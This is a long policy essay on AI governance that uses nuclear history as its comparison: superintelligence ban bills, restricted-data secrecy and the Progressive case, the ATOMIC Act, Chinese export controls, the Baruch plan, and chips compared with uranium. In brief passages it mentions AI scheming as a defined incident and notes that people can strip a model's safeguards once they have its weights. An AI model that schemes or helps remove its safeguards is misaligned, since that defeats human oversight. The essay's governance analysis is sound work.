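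Twelve days later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would halt work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until the department had staff and rules, and companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) notes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

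| | AEC under the 1946 Act | Sunstein's commission | Sanders–Casar department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Five full-time commissioners, with scientific and military committees | Five members, one of them chair | Cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers |
| Removal | Only for the causes listed in the Act | Probably at the president's will, unless he promises otherwise | Presumably at the president's will, as for other cabinet secretaries |
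| Scope | Owned the plants and material, made the weapons, controlled information | Rules, investigations, company reports, fines and emergency orders | Bans superintelligence, approves and monitors advanced models |
| Congress | Joint Committee with a right to full information | No special committee proposed | No special committee in the sponsors' summary |

Sunstein would prefer an independent commission, to reduce political pressure. But he writes that the Supreme Court has recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others. Congress therefore probably cannot give an AI commission the protection it gave the AEC. He suggests the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause, but admits nobody could enforce the promise.

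Protection from removal would probably matter more for an AI commission than it did for the AEC, whose commissioners Truman overruled even though their jobs were protected. The AEC mostly made weapons for the president, whereas an AI commission would regulate companies and sometimes have to refuse one the president favoured. Donald Trump told the UN in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States would keep its lead. A commissioner who could lose the job for slowing an American company would find it hard to do so.

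Congress has other ways to limit a president, such as requiring officials to report a decision and wait before acting on it. In 1946 it forbade the AEC to license any new civilian use of atomic energy until Congress had received a report on that use and been in session for 90 days. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an official's decision by resolution, without the president's signature, but Congress may still require a delay while it considers passing a law. A similar delay before the release of the most capable AI models would bind even a commission whose members feared for their jobs. It would be far too slow for every model, so Congress would have to limit it to those that raise a new kind of danger.

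Limits on the president matter even more for the Sanders–Casar bill because its terms leave so much to judgement. The bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some people would say that existing models already do. The pause would begin at a level of computing that OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed in 2023. Officials would have to decide what counts as a broad range, whereas chemists can test whether a sample is plutonium. Violators could face 20 years in prison. The official in charge would presumably answer to a president who could order a looser or harsher reading.

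Neither design would have the agency build AI, so both avoid the AEC's conflict between making a technology and regulating it. Both are also more open to cooperating with allies than Congress was in 1946. Sunstein's commission could work with its foreign counterparts, and the department would seek international agreements.

Neither proposal creates anything like the Joint Committee. Congress could give an AI committee the same right to information and avoid the old committee's mistakes by, for example, limiting how long members serve and letting other committees see the same material. The right to information would not be enough by itself. The House and Senate intelligence committees have long had a right, in the same words, to be "fully and currently informed", but the 9/11 Commission still called congressional oversight of intelligence dysfunctional.

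A civilian agency would find it harder to keep custody of military AI than of bombs. The AEC could lend the armed forces bomb casings and keep the nuclear cores, but a model has no equivalent part to hold back. Civilian custody would end once the Defense Department had a copy of the weights on its own computers. The agency could still set rules for how officers used the model and inspect records of its use, but it would need the president's support to enforce the rules.

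## Secrecy by law: restricted data and its possible use for AI

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the AEC control over the plants and the material, and also over what people could say about atomic energy. It created a legal category, restricted data, that covered "all data concerning" the "manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate power. In *Security Classification of Information*, a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Quist calls the Act and its 1954 successor the only American statutes to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information.

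A fact that fits the Act's definition of restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, or "born classified". Other official secrets become secret only when somebody in government decides they should be, but with restricted data officials have only the power to release it. The fact doesn't have to come from the government. A physicist working at home with only textbooks who found a new way to build a nuclear bomb would hold restricted data. The Act doesn't forbid working it out, but it forbids telling anyone who lacks a clearance. Quist points out that the physicist might lack a clearance too, and so have no right to keep the discovery.

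Congress at first intended narrower restrictions. McMahon's first draft left basic science unrestricted and controlled only "related technical information", but the drafters could not find a workable line between the two. Many members also thought the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect atomic secrets, and the Canadian spy case strengthened that view.

The penalties for disclosing restricted data depend on intent. Under the 1946 Act, a person who disclosed it in order to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if the jury recommended it. Congress later removed the death penalty, and the maximum is now life in prison. A person who only has reason to believe that the disclosure would injure the United States or help a foreign country faces up to ten years.

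| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons data | Manufacture and use | Design, manufacture and use |
| Test for release | Publication would not "adversely" affect defence and security | Publication would pose no "undue risk" to them |
| Who decides | The AEC | The AEC, jointly with the Defense Department for data mainly about the military use of weapons |
| Review | From time to time | Continuous |
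| Stated reason for sharing | Scientific progress | Scientific and industrial progress, and public understanding |

The new test for release was the most important change. Almost any technical fact might help an enemy slightly, so officials who applied the 1946 wording strictly could release very little. The 1954 wording let them accept a small risk in return for a benefit, such as a commercial reactor industry. In 1955 the AEC began issuing permits that let companies use restricted data for civilian business.

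Regulations issued in 1998 weakened the secret-from-birth rule for private discoveries. In practice, privately produced information became restricted data only if the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary personally determined in writing that it was. A Secretary first did so in June 2001, for SILEX, a laser method of separating isotopes.

### The Progressive case

The AEC usually got its way by asking. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article by Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop private research on centrifuges for enriching uranium, and they did.

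In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The managing editor sent a copy to the Energy Department, which had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's control of secrets, and asked it to check the technical details. Officials found restricted data in the article and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

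American judges presume that a prior restraint, a court order forbidding publication in advance, violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority wrote that the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

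The magazine argued that Morland had relied on public sources, that the country was not at war, and that the government's fears were guesswork. According to an affidavit in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic secret took up only eleven lines of the manuscript. The government replied that scattered public facts could become secret once somebody combined them. Bethe gave evidence for the government that no public source described the design. An expert for the magazine cited Bethe's own published article on the hydrogen bomb.

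In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", because it takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He also thought wrongly allowing the article would be the worse mistake, because it might help bring about a nuclear war, which would be irreversible, while the country could later repair the damage to press freedom from wrongly stopping it.

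That comparison leaves out how likely each mistake was to lead to the worst outcome. An injunction would certainly restrict the press, whereas the article could contribute to a nuclear war only if a country used it to build hydrogen bombs and then fought with them. Warren also called the damage "immediate", although by his own account a reader would need an entire industry to make use of the article. He was more convincing when he argued that the public didn't need the technical details to debate nuclear policy. The Federation of American Scientists, which had begun as the atomic scientists' lobby against military secrecy, urged the two sides to settle out of court. Warren offered them a panel of mediators before he issued the injunction on 26 March.

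The order soon had absurd results. A reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel* spent a week in public libraries and published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. The editor of *The Progressive* said in a recording by MPR (1979) that he was not allowed to say whether that article was accurate. In September another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing essentially the same information as Morland's article. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*.

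Because the government dropped the case, no higher court ruled on whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret from birth. Warren's decision does not bind other courts. It also does not clearly settle the question, since he wrote that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act.

### What the rule protected and what it cost

Five countries had the hydrogen bomb when Warren ruled in March 1979. Since then only India and North Korea have announced tests of one, and many experts doubt the Indian claim. The article evidently did not set off a rush to build one, which fits Warren's remark about industry better than his fear of a shortcut.

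The basic ideas behind the atomic bomb were even harder to protect. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to weapons secrets to design one from public sources, and within about three years they had a credible plutonium design. British scientists had already rediscovered most of what the 1946 Act kept from them. Engineering details were harder to rediscover. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, took home centrifuge designs that saved his country years of work. But the designs belonged to a European company, so American secrecy law could not have stopped him.

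The restricted data rules therefore seem to have helped most where they covered know-how that a rival could otherwise get only by building and testing. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest that the rules also succeeded indirectly, since there are no public reports of a non-state group obtaining a nuclear weapon. Secrecy may have helped, but such groups would also have needed fissile material, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

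The drawbacks are easier to see. The four centrifuge companies gave up work on a method that proved far more efficient than the one the government was using. Officials decided to develop the hydrogen bomb with almost no public debate. Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data*, describes how officials repeatedly redrew the line between secret and public as their aims changed, so the definition sounded automatic but still depended on their judgement. James Newman and Byron Miller, who had helped draft the 1946 Act, were soon mocking it, comparing the country to a tribe that locks up an image of its war god for fear that someone will copy it (quoted in Quist).

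### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher consider whether Congress could do something similar for AI. Congress would let certain agencies declare types of AI research secret, including research by universities and private companies, and anyone who published it would face penalties like those for disclosing other official secrets. This would aim to keep methods for building dangerous systems from terrorists and rival states. They compare computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They do not recommend that the government prioritize the idea.

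Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to be the main legal obstacle. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a student who had written an encryption program, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish it. The courts that heard his case treated source code, which programmers write and read, as speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only machines read. The case set no binding precedent, but Mark and Scher infer that research papers and training algorithms are probably protected speech, while model weights probably are not, because people don't use trillions of numbers to communicate ideas.

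If they are right, a government could restrict the release of a model much more easily than the publication of a paper on how to build one. It would need a prior restraint to stop a paper, and that restraint would have to meet something like the test from the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no demonstration of destruction by AI. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the government better evidence that AI agents can do harm, but a court would ask what harm a particular paper would cause. A paper on a more efficient training method, for example, would do damage only if somebody used the method to build a model, the model turned out to be dangerous, and nobody contained it. A judge as cautious as Warren might accept that as grounds for a restraint, but a judge who took seriously the test's requirement that harm be "immediate" would not.

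Punishing people after a leak would also be difficult. A trial can force the government to confirm or reveal the secrets it wants to protect, so officials often prefer to discipline leakers quietly. Prosecutors who do bring a case tend to use the Espionage Act. In 2008 they used it against Ben-Ami Kadish, an American accused of passing documents to Israel, even though some of the documents contained restricted data.

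A president could not easily create such a system alone. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher doubt that the Defense Production Act would be enough, because it exists to secure supplies, not to suppress information. A new agency might also be too slow. Ordinarily, two White House reviews of a major rule can take 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days for public comment in between. The steps Mark and Scher list for approving a new questionnaire to companies add up to 268 days, although they give the total as 208. Developers can release several models in that time, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this process.

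Acting faster would have a drawback, because outsiders use these procedures to point out when a rule is too broad. This criticism is especially important for secrecy rules, because the people best able to show that a fact is harmless may not be allowed to discuss it.

### Why AI research would be harder to keep secret

The Atomic Energy Act could define restricted data fairly narrowly because bombs and fissile material are specific things. A similar definition for AI, such as "all data concerning the training of advanced models", would cover much of computer science. A definition based on danger would require lawmakers to decide where science ends and technical secrets begin, which McMahon's drafters were unable to do.

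Much of the material is also public already. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in an open paper in 2017, and students learn the main training methods in ordinary courses. A law could therefore keep only new advances secret, and people elsewhere might make the same ones. American law would not bind a laboratory in Beijing or Paris, just as Szilard could not stop Joliot-Curie from publishing. Within the United States, frontier developers employ many foreign citizens, who generally cannot get security clearances, so a strict rule would exclude some of the people who make the discoveries.

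The AEC controlled the only plants where most atomic research could be put to use. AI companies, by contrast, sell access to their models, so even if their methods stayed secret, rivals could still train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a later secrecy order cannot recover those copies.

Some AI results may still be better kept secret. The First Amendment limits the government, not employers, so companies can and do keep their best methods secret. Developers could also agree to show a small class of dangerous findings to an outside panel before publishing them, as physicists did under Gregory Breit in 1940. A voluntary agreement would avoid the constitutional problem, but a company that thought the panel too strict could leave. The agreement would also need an exception for safety findings,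 because other developers need them to avoid the same accidents.

### The ATOMIC Act

AI raises a new problem for restricted data. If a chatbot worked out a feature of a hydrogen bomb that the government had never released, its answer would meet the legal definition of restricted data as soon as it appeared on screen, even if the model had learned only from public documents. The 1998 rule calls for a personal decision by the Secretary of Energy, which is practical only if such discoveries are rare.

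The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or ATOMIC Act, would have the Energy Department's national laboratories test the most advanced AI models for nuclear risks, and would require developers to give the laboratories access. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California, introduced the bill on 27 July. The programme would run for seven years and report to Congress annually (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would cover developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News (2026) reports that it would also cover developers that use very large amounts of compute.

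The bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" to include, among other things:

- producing restricted data;
- giving help likely to serve someone trying to get a nuclear weapon or nuclear material unlawfully;
- losing control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities;
- scheming behaviour related to any of these.

The national laboratories are the right place for such tests, because a company cannot check its model's answers against secrets it does not have. But secrecy would also make the results awkward to use. If a laboratory told a company which answers were restricted data, it would confirm that they were correct, much as the government confirmed that Morland had found something when it sued *The Progressive*. The department could give clearances to a few of the company's engineers, as the AEC did for the reactor industry. Or it could report only that a model had failed in a general area,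 though that would make the fault harder to fix.

The bill's focus on the largest developers is less convincing. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that testing their models would in effect cover those of smaller developers, because companies such as DeepSeek train on the bigger models' answers. But a model trained this way does not necessarily inherit the original's safeguards, and its developer may add other abilities. People can also remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights. The laboratories could test any freely downloadable model without its developer's cooperation, so Congress could easily add such models to the programme.

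Caprio described the bill as research, not a set of "guardrails", and the sponsors' summary mentions no power to block a release. The government would learn from an incident that a model was dangerous, but Congress would still have to decide how to respond.

### China's draft export controls

China has proposed a narrower kind of control. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The additions include technologies for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and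 PV for export controls* (2026). The ministry said it partly wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself.

The Chinese draft excludes anything already public through academic papers or open-source releases. In 1979 the American government argued the opposite, that a fact could still be secret after it was published. China's approach is easier to enforce, because officials do not have to chase information that anyone can download. But it does not let them stop someone from combining public facts into something more dangerous, which was what Warren feared.

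The controls would apply only when technology leaves the country, whereas restricted data is secret even between two Americans in the same laboratory. Chinese researchers could therefore keep sharing methods at home, and companies could still release models openly under a simplified licensing procedure. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, which would protect the companies' sales but leave the models exposed to distillation by foreign rivals.

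## International control and the control of materials

American planners in 1946 doubted that secrecy would protect the United States for long, because physicists everywhere knew the basic science. They put more trust in controlling materials. Both ways of making a bomb started with uranium and required either a separation plant or a reactor. Plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford were huge, expensive and fixed in place, so an outside body could own or at least monitor them.

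### Cornering the ore

Groves had already tried to control uranium for one side's benefit. To find out where it was, staff of the secret Murray Hill Area Project first went through tens of thousands of documents, most of them in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to uranium and to thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into another bomb fuel. To hide the cost from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014).

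The richest source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Much of its ore was 65 to 75 percent uranium oxide, according to Wikipedia, while American ore typically contained less than 1 percent. Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the mine's output in 1945. That July, Britain and the United States agreed to allocate all of the ore to the United States while the war lasted, which left Britain without a reserve, as the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* records.

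In September 1944 Groves had forecast that the Trust could control 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. In a secret letter of December 1945 to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, Groves (1945) put the Trust countries' share of current output even higher. But his figures for poorer ore were much less favourable:

| Uranium source | Trust countries | Others |
|---|---|---|
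| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large lower-grade deposits, ready for early commercial use | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large low-grade deposits, usable in ten years or more if cost does not matter | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Russia and Argentina) |

Groves told Patterson that complete control was impossible, but he still thought Russia could not challenge the Trust soon "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Poor ore is expensive to use because it means mining and processing much more rock. Producing a tonne of uranium oxide takes about 1.5 tonnes of ore that is 65 percent oxide, but 200 tonnes of ore that is half a percent oxide. Stalin was willing to disregard the costs. The Soviet Union got most of its first ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia while it built mines in remote parts of its own territory, and by 1948 it had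 enough for industrial-scale enrichment.

The Trust's percentage share was also a poor measure of safety. Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. Once the Soviet Union could find that much, it hardly mattered how much more the Trust had.

From November 1945 Groves usually said that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away, and his belief in the ore monopoly was an important reason. He did not explain this because the buying programme was secret, so few people could correct him. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Bush, Conant and Szilard expected the Soviet Union to find good ore fairly quickly, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point. Bush and Conant had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise raw materials. The first Soviet test came less than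 a year after those four years ended.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, set up a committee on international control under his deputy, Dean Acheson, partly to keep atomic diplomacy in his own department and away from Congress. The committee, which included Groves, gave the detailed work to five consultants, with David Lilienthal as chairman. Three were business executives, and Oppenheimer had to teach the others how a bomb worked. The consultants had expected only to list the options, but after seven weeks they agreed unanimously on a plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

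Earlier proposals, including one Bush wrote in November 1945, would have let each country run its own plants and sent inspectors to check them. Lilienthal's board thought this would fail because the same plant can make fuel for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with it. A government that later decided to build bombs would already have the plants it needed.

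The board proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, and own and operate every plant that could make material for a bomb. Governments could not lawfully run such plants, so any national enrichment plant an inspector found would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the system broke down. The board's plan could not stop a determined government from sending soldiers to seize the plants on its territory and using their output to make bombs. But everyone would know about the seizure, and the government would need time to make the bombs. Other countries could use that time to respond, and they would have plants of their own to fall back on.

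Countries would keep the safer activities, including power stations that ran on "denatured" fuel. Oppenheimer proposed adding another isotope to uranium-235 or plutonium so that it would no longer work in a bomb. Newspapers questioned whether this was possible, and Groves brought together leading scientists from the project to consider it, as the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) announced in April. Zaidi and Dafoe call the reliance on denaturing misguided, which seems too harsh for uranium. Most nuclear power stations today run on uranium-235 heavily diluted with uranium-238, a mixture that cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The idea failed for plutonium because designers can make a bomb from almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes that a power reactor produces.

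The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages, beginning with raw materials and ending with the bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures could save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. It also left open whether the authority would destroy or keep the existing ones, probably because Americans disagreed about this.

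### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, so he rewrote it and presented his version on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that reversed Baruch's order by banning and destroying atomic weapons before setting up international controls.

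| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | The authority owns and runs them | Private companies may run them under licence or inspection | Stay under national control |
| Dangerous plants | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | Stay under national control |
| American bombs | Given up at the last stage | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
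| Violations | Seizing a plant warns other countries | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not a central issue | Does not apply to atomic matters | Applies to everything |

Much of the argument was about the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block a decision. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this pointless, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was war, and other countries could go to war without the Security Council's approval. Baruch had turned a minor legal matter into a public test of Soviet good faith, which made it hard for him to compromise.

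Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made a more serious objection. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its research progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of resources, so the Soviet Union would have to give up one of these at the start. The United States could then walk away, having learned a great deal and given up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto and treat it as one of Baruch's changes. But Acheson's committee had also put raw materials first, so Baruch made an existing problem worse.

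Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided. The United States would have destroyed its bombs almost at once, without any reliable way of checking that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Historians doubt that Moscow expected anyone to accept it. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet support, Baruch's plan had no chance, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

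### What the negotiators could promise to share

The American offer depended on sharing knowledge, but Congress was making that harder. In late 1945 Byrnes tried to leave sceptical members of Congress out of atomic diplomacy, and they undermined him. At a conference in Moscow that December, he presented a proposal without the key passages on proceeding in stages, and Truman made him put them back. After the Canadian spy scandal broke in February 1946, senators rewrote McMahon's bill to protect secrets more strictly.

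Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, with its ban on sharing information abroad, seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The ban did not make Baruch's offer legally impossible, because a later treaty could have overridden it. But the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory first and then rely on American legislators, who had just tightened the secrecy rules, to allow the later stages.

American officials also feared that negotiations would reveal the Trust's uranium purchases. The United States was proposing international ownership of the world's ore while secretly buying as much as it could. Stalin knew something about the purchases from Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy at the British embassy in Washington. The secrecy therefore did little to hide them from the Soviet Union, but it kept Americans from asking how they could be reconciled with Baruch's offer.

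### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more causes of failure than it took to defeat it. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe and were confident of staying ahead in an arms race. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran.

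Inspection would also have been a problem even with better relations, because inspectors who learned enough to reassure Washington would have learned where to bomb. In the late 1940s American war planners struggled to choose targets in the Soviet Union because they had little information about it. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had atomic weapons, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening it with war. The Soviet Union therefore had reason to fear inspectors, whatever Stalin's other motives. This problem seems the most important one for anyone designing a new agreement, since more skilful diplomacy would not have removed it.

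Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless find it amazing that the idea got so far. They suggest that a radical plan can become official policy when a technology is extremely disruptive and people have lost faith in ordinary politics, as many had after the war. But much of the support was weak. Baruch would accept only a deal in which the United States gave up little, and Truman lost interest by mid-1946. In 1947 Oppenheimer, who had done the most to design the plan, asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. In surveys from September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought other countries would soon have it.

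Wartime secrecy made it harder to use this support while it lasted. Bohr and a few others had thought about control before Hiroshima, but most officials did not know about the bomb project. The United States had no detailed plan until March 1946, seven months after the bombing. By then the spy scandal had broken, and the diplomat George Kennan had sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow, arguing against cooperation with the Soviet Union. A government that wanted a similar agreement on AI would benefit from drafting it before a crisis, since there may be little time afterwards.

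In a 2025 RAND study, Boudreaux and colleagues give another explanation, which Hatz summarises. They conclude that the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that any plan that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. They contrast Baruch's plan with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

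The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty also preserved an existing lead. It allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons and required all other members to forgo them, yet most countries joined. Unequal terms probably prevent an agreement only when a country that would have to accept a weaker position thinks it could do better by refusing. The Soviet Union was in that situation in 1946, and China may be in it now in AI.

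The treaty's success also counts against one of the board's main conclusions, that inspection offered no security. Under the treaty, countries keep their own plants and IAEA inspectors check that nobody diverts the material, which is close to the system Lilienthal's board rejected. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) notes that only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, although President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. But the board was right that a country with its own plants can change its mind. Inspection did not stop North Korea, which joined the treaty, left it and then tested a bomb.

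The United States has made no offer on AI comparable to Baruch's offer to give up the bomb in return for international control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes the country as publicly committed to winning an AI race, and quotes Vice President J.D. Vance telling a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. That July, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which Beijing can easily see as an attempt to preserve an American lead.

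### Chips as the new uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for controlling AI through its hardware. It argues that governments can control chips in a way they cannot control data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects made by very few companies. The paper compares chips to uranium, but Hatz notes that it borrows only the general idea of controlling an input, because chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and people can release a trained model's weights.

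Others have built on the comparison. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz's review also covers, proposes that a group of countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and deny essential inputs to countries that stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues return to the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control. How well such plans could work depends on how closely chips resemble uranium in four respects.

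**Concentration of supply.** The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than the supply of uranium. In 1945 only rich uranium ore was finite and concentrated, as Groves's figures show, although AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which opposes the nuclear comparison, describes uranium in general that way. A country without rich ore could mine more low-grade ore, but a country without advanced chips has to reproduce one of the most difficult manufacturing processes there is. In this respect, chips are more like the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge than the ore that fed them. Most of the best chips come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

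Nuclear work leaves physical traces. Air samples collected by American aircraft revealed the first Soviet test. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that a rival's progress in AI would be harder to detect. A chip in a warehouse leaves no such trace, though large data centres are easier to find because they need so much power and cooling. Baker, another author in Hatz's review, thinks an AI treaty could be about as manageable to verify as nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early.

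Control is weakest before chips reach a data centre. American prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Smuggling chips is less dangerous than smuggling plutonium, at least for now. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb, so a single theft could be a disaster. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, so inspectors could miss a few hundred and still do a useful job. A company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, so keeping it from obtaining the hardware does not necessarily stop it from training a model.

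Better designs can reduce the amount of fissile material a bomb requires, but physics sets a minimum. By contrast, the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods. If it halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,100 in five years and fewer than 100 in ten.

Chip controls could still hold back a rival at the frontier, where developers compete to use the most computing power. They would be much less useful for keeping a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands, because inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller amounts of hardware. Relying on them for that purpose would repeat Groves's mistake with ore, since controlling a large share of the supply protects a country only if the remainder is too small to be used for the same end. A data centre too small to train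 today's best models may be able to train equally capable ones in a few years.

A model's weights can be copied in hours, and the original stays where it was. Plutonium is harder to spread, because anyone who gives away a kilogram no longer has it and needs a reactor to make more. A thief who copies a model's weights still needs chips to run them, and a lot of chips to run them for millions of users, so hardware controls would limit the damage from a theft but cannot undo it.

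Copying also removes the warning on which the Acheson–Lilienthal plan relied, which was that other countries would see a government seize a plant. If an international authority trained the most powerful models in data centres around the world, a government could still seize one of those centres, and everyone would notice. But the government might do better to copy the model weights secretly. The authority would have to guard its weights at least as carefully as its chips, and it could not count on detecting a theft.

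### Whether there is a point of enough

The two technologies may also differ in how much a country gains by having more. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack (a "secure second strike"), more warheads add little to its safety. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nobody can yet see a similar plateau for AI.

The planners of 1946 were far from the nuclear plateau. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of that year, and each additional one mattered. Serious limits came much later, when both superpowers had more weapons than they could use. They signed their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles in 1972. Because they had reached the plateau, each could accept a limit without becoming much less safe. The plateau alone did not make them stop, since both had already built thousands more weapons than retaliation required.

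AI's strategic value is continuous, according to AI Frontiers. A better model might help a country design weapons, run factories and do research, and a still better one might help it do them better. If so, agreeing to a limit would deny the leading country further gains and the country behind it the chance to catch up. Governments could then never expect to reach a stage like the one at which the 1968 treaty became possible, when both main rivals had enough nuclear weapons.

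In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. A country with inferior AI could still destroy its rival's cities, so the country with better AI could not safely attack it or dictate to it. If he is right, nuclear weapons would limit the military value of AI.

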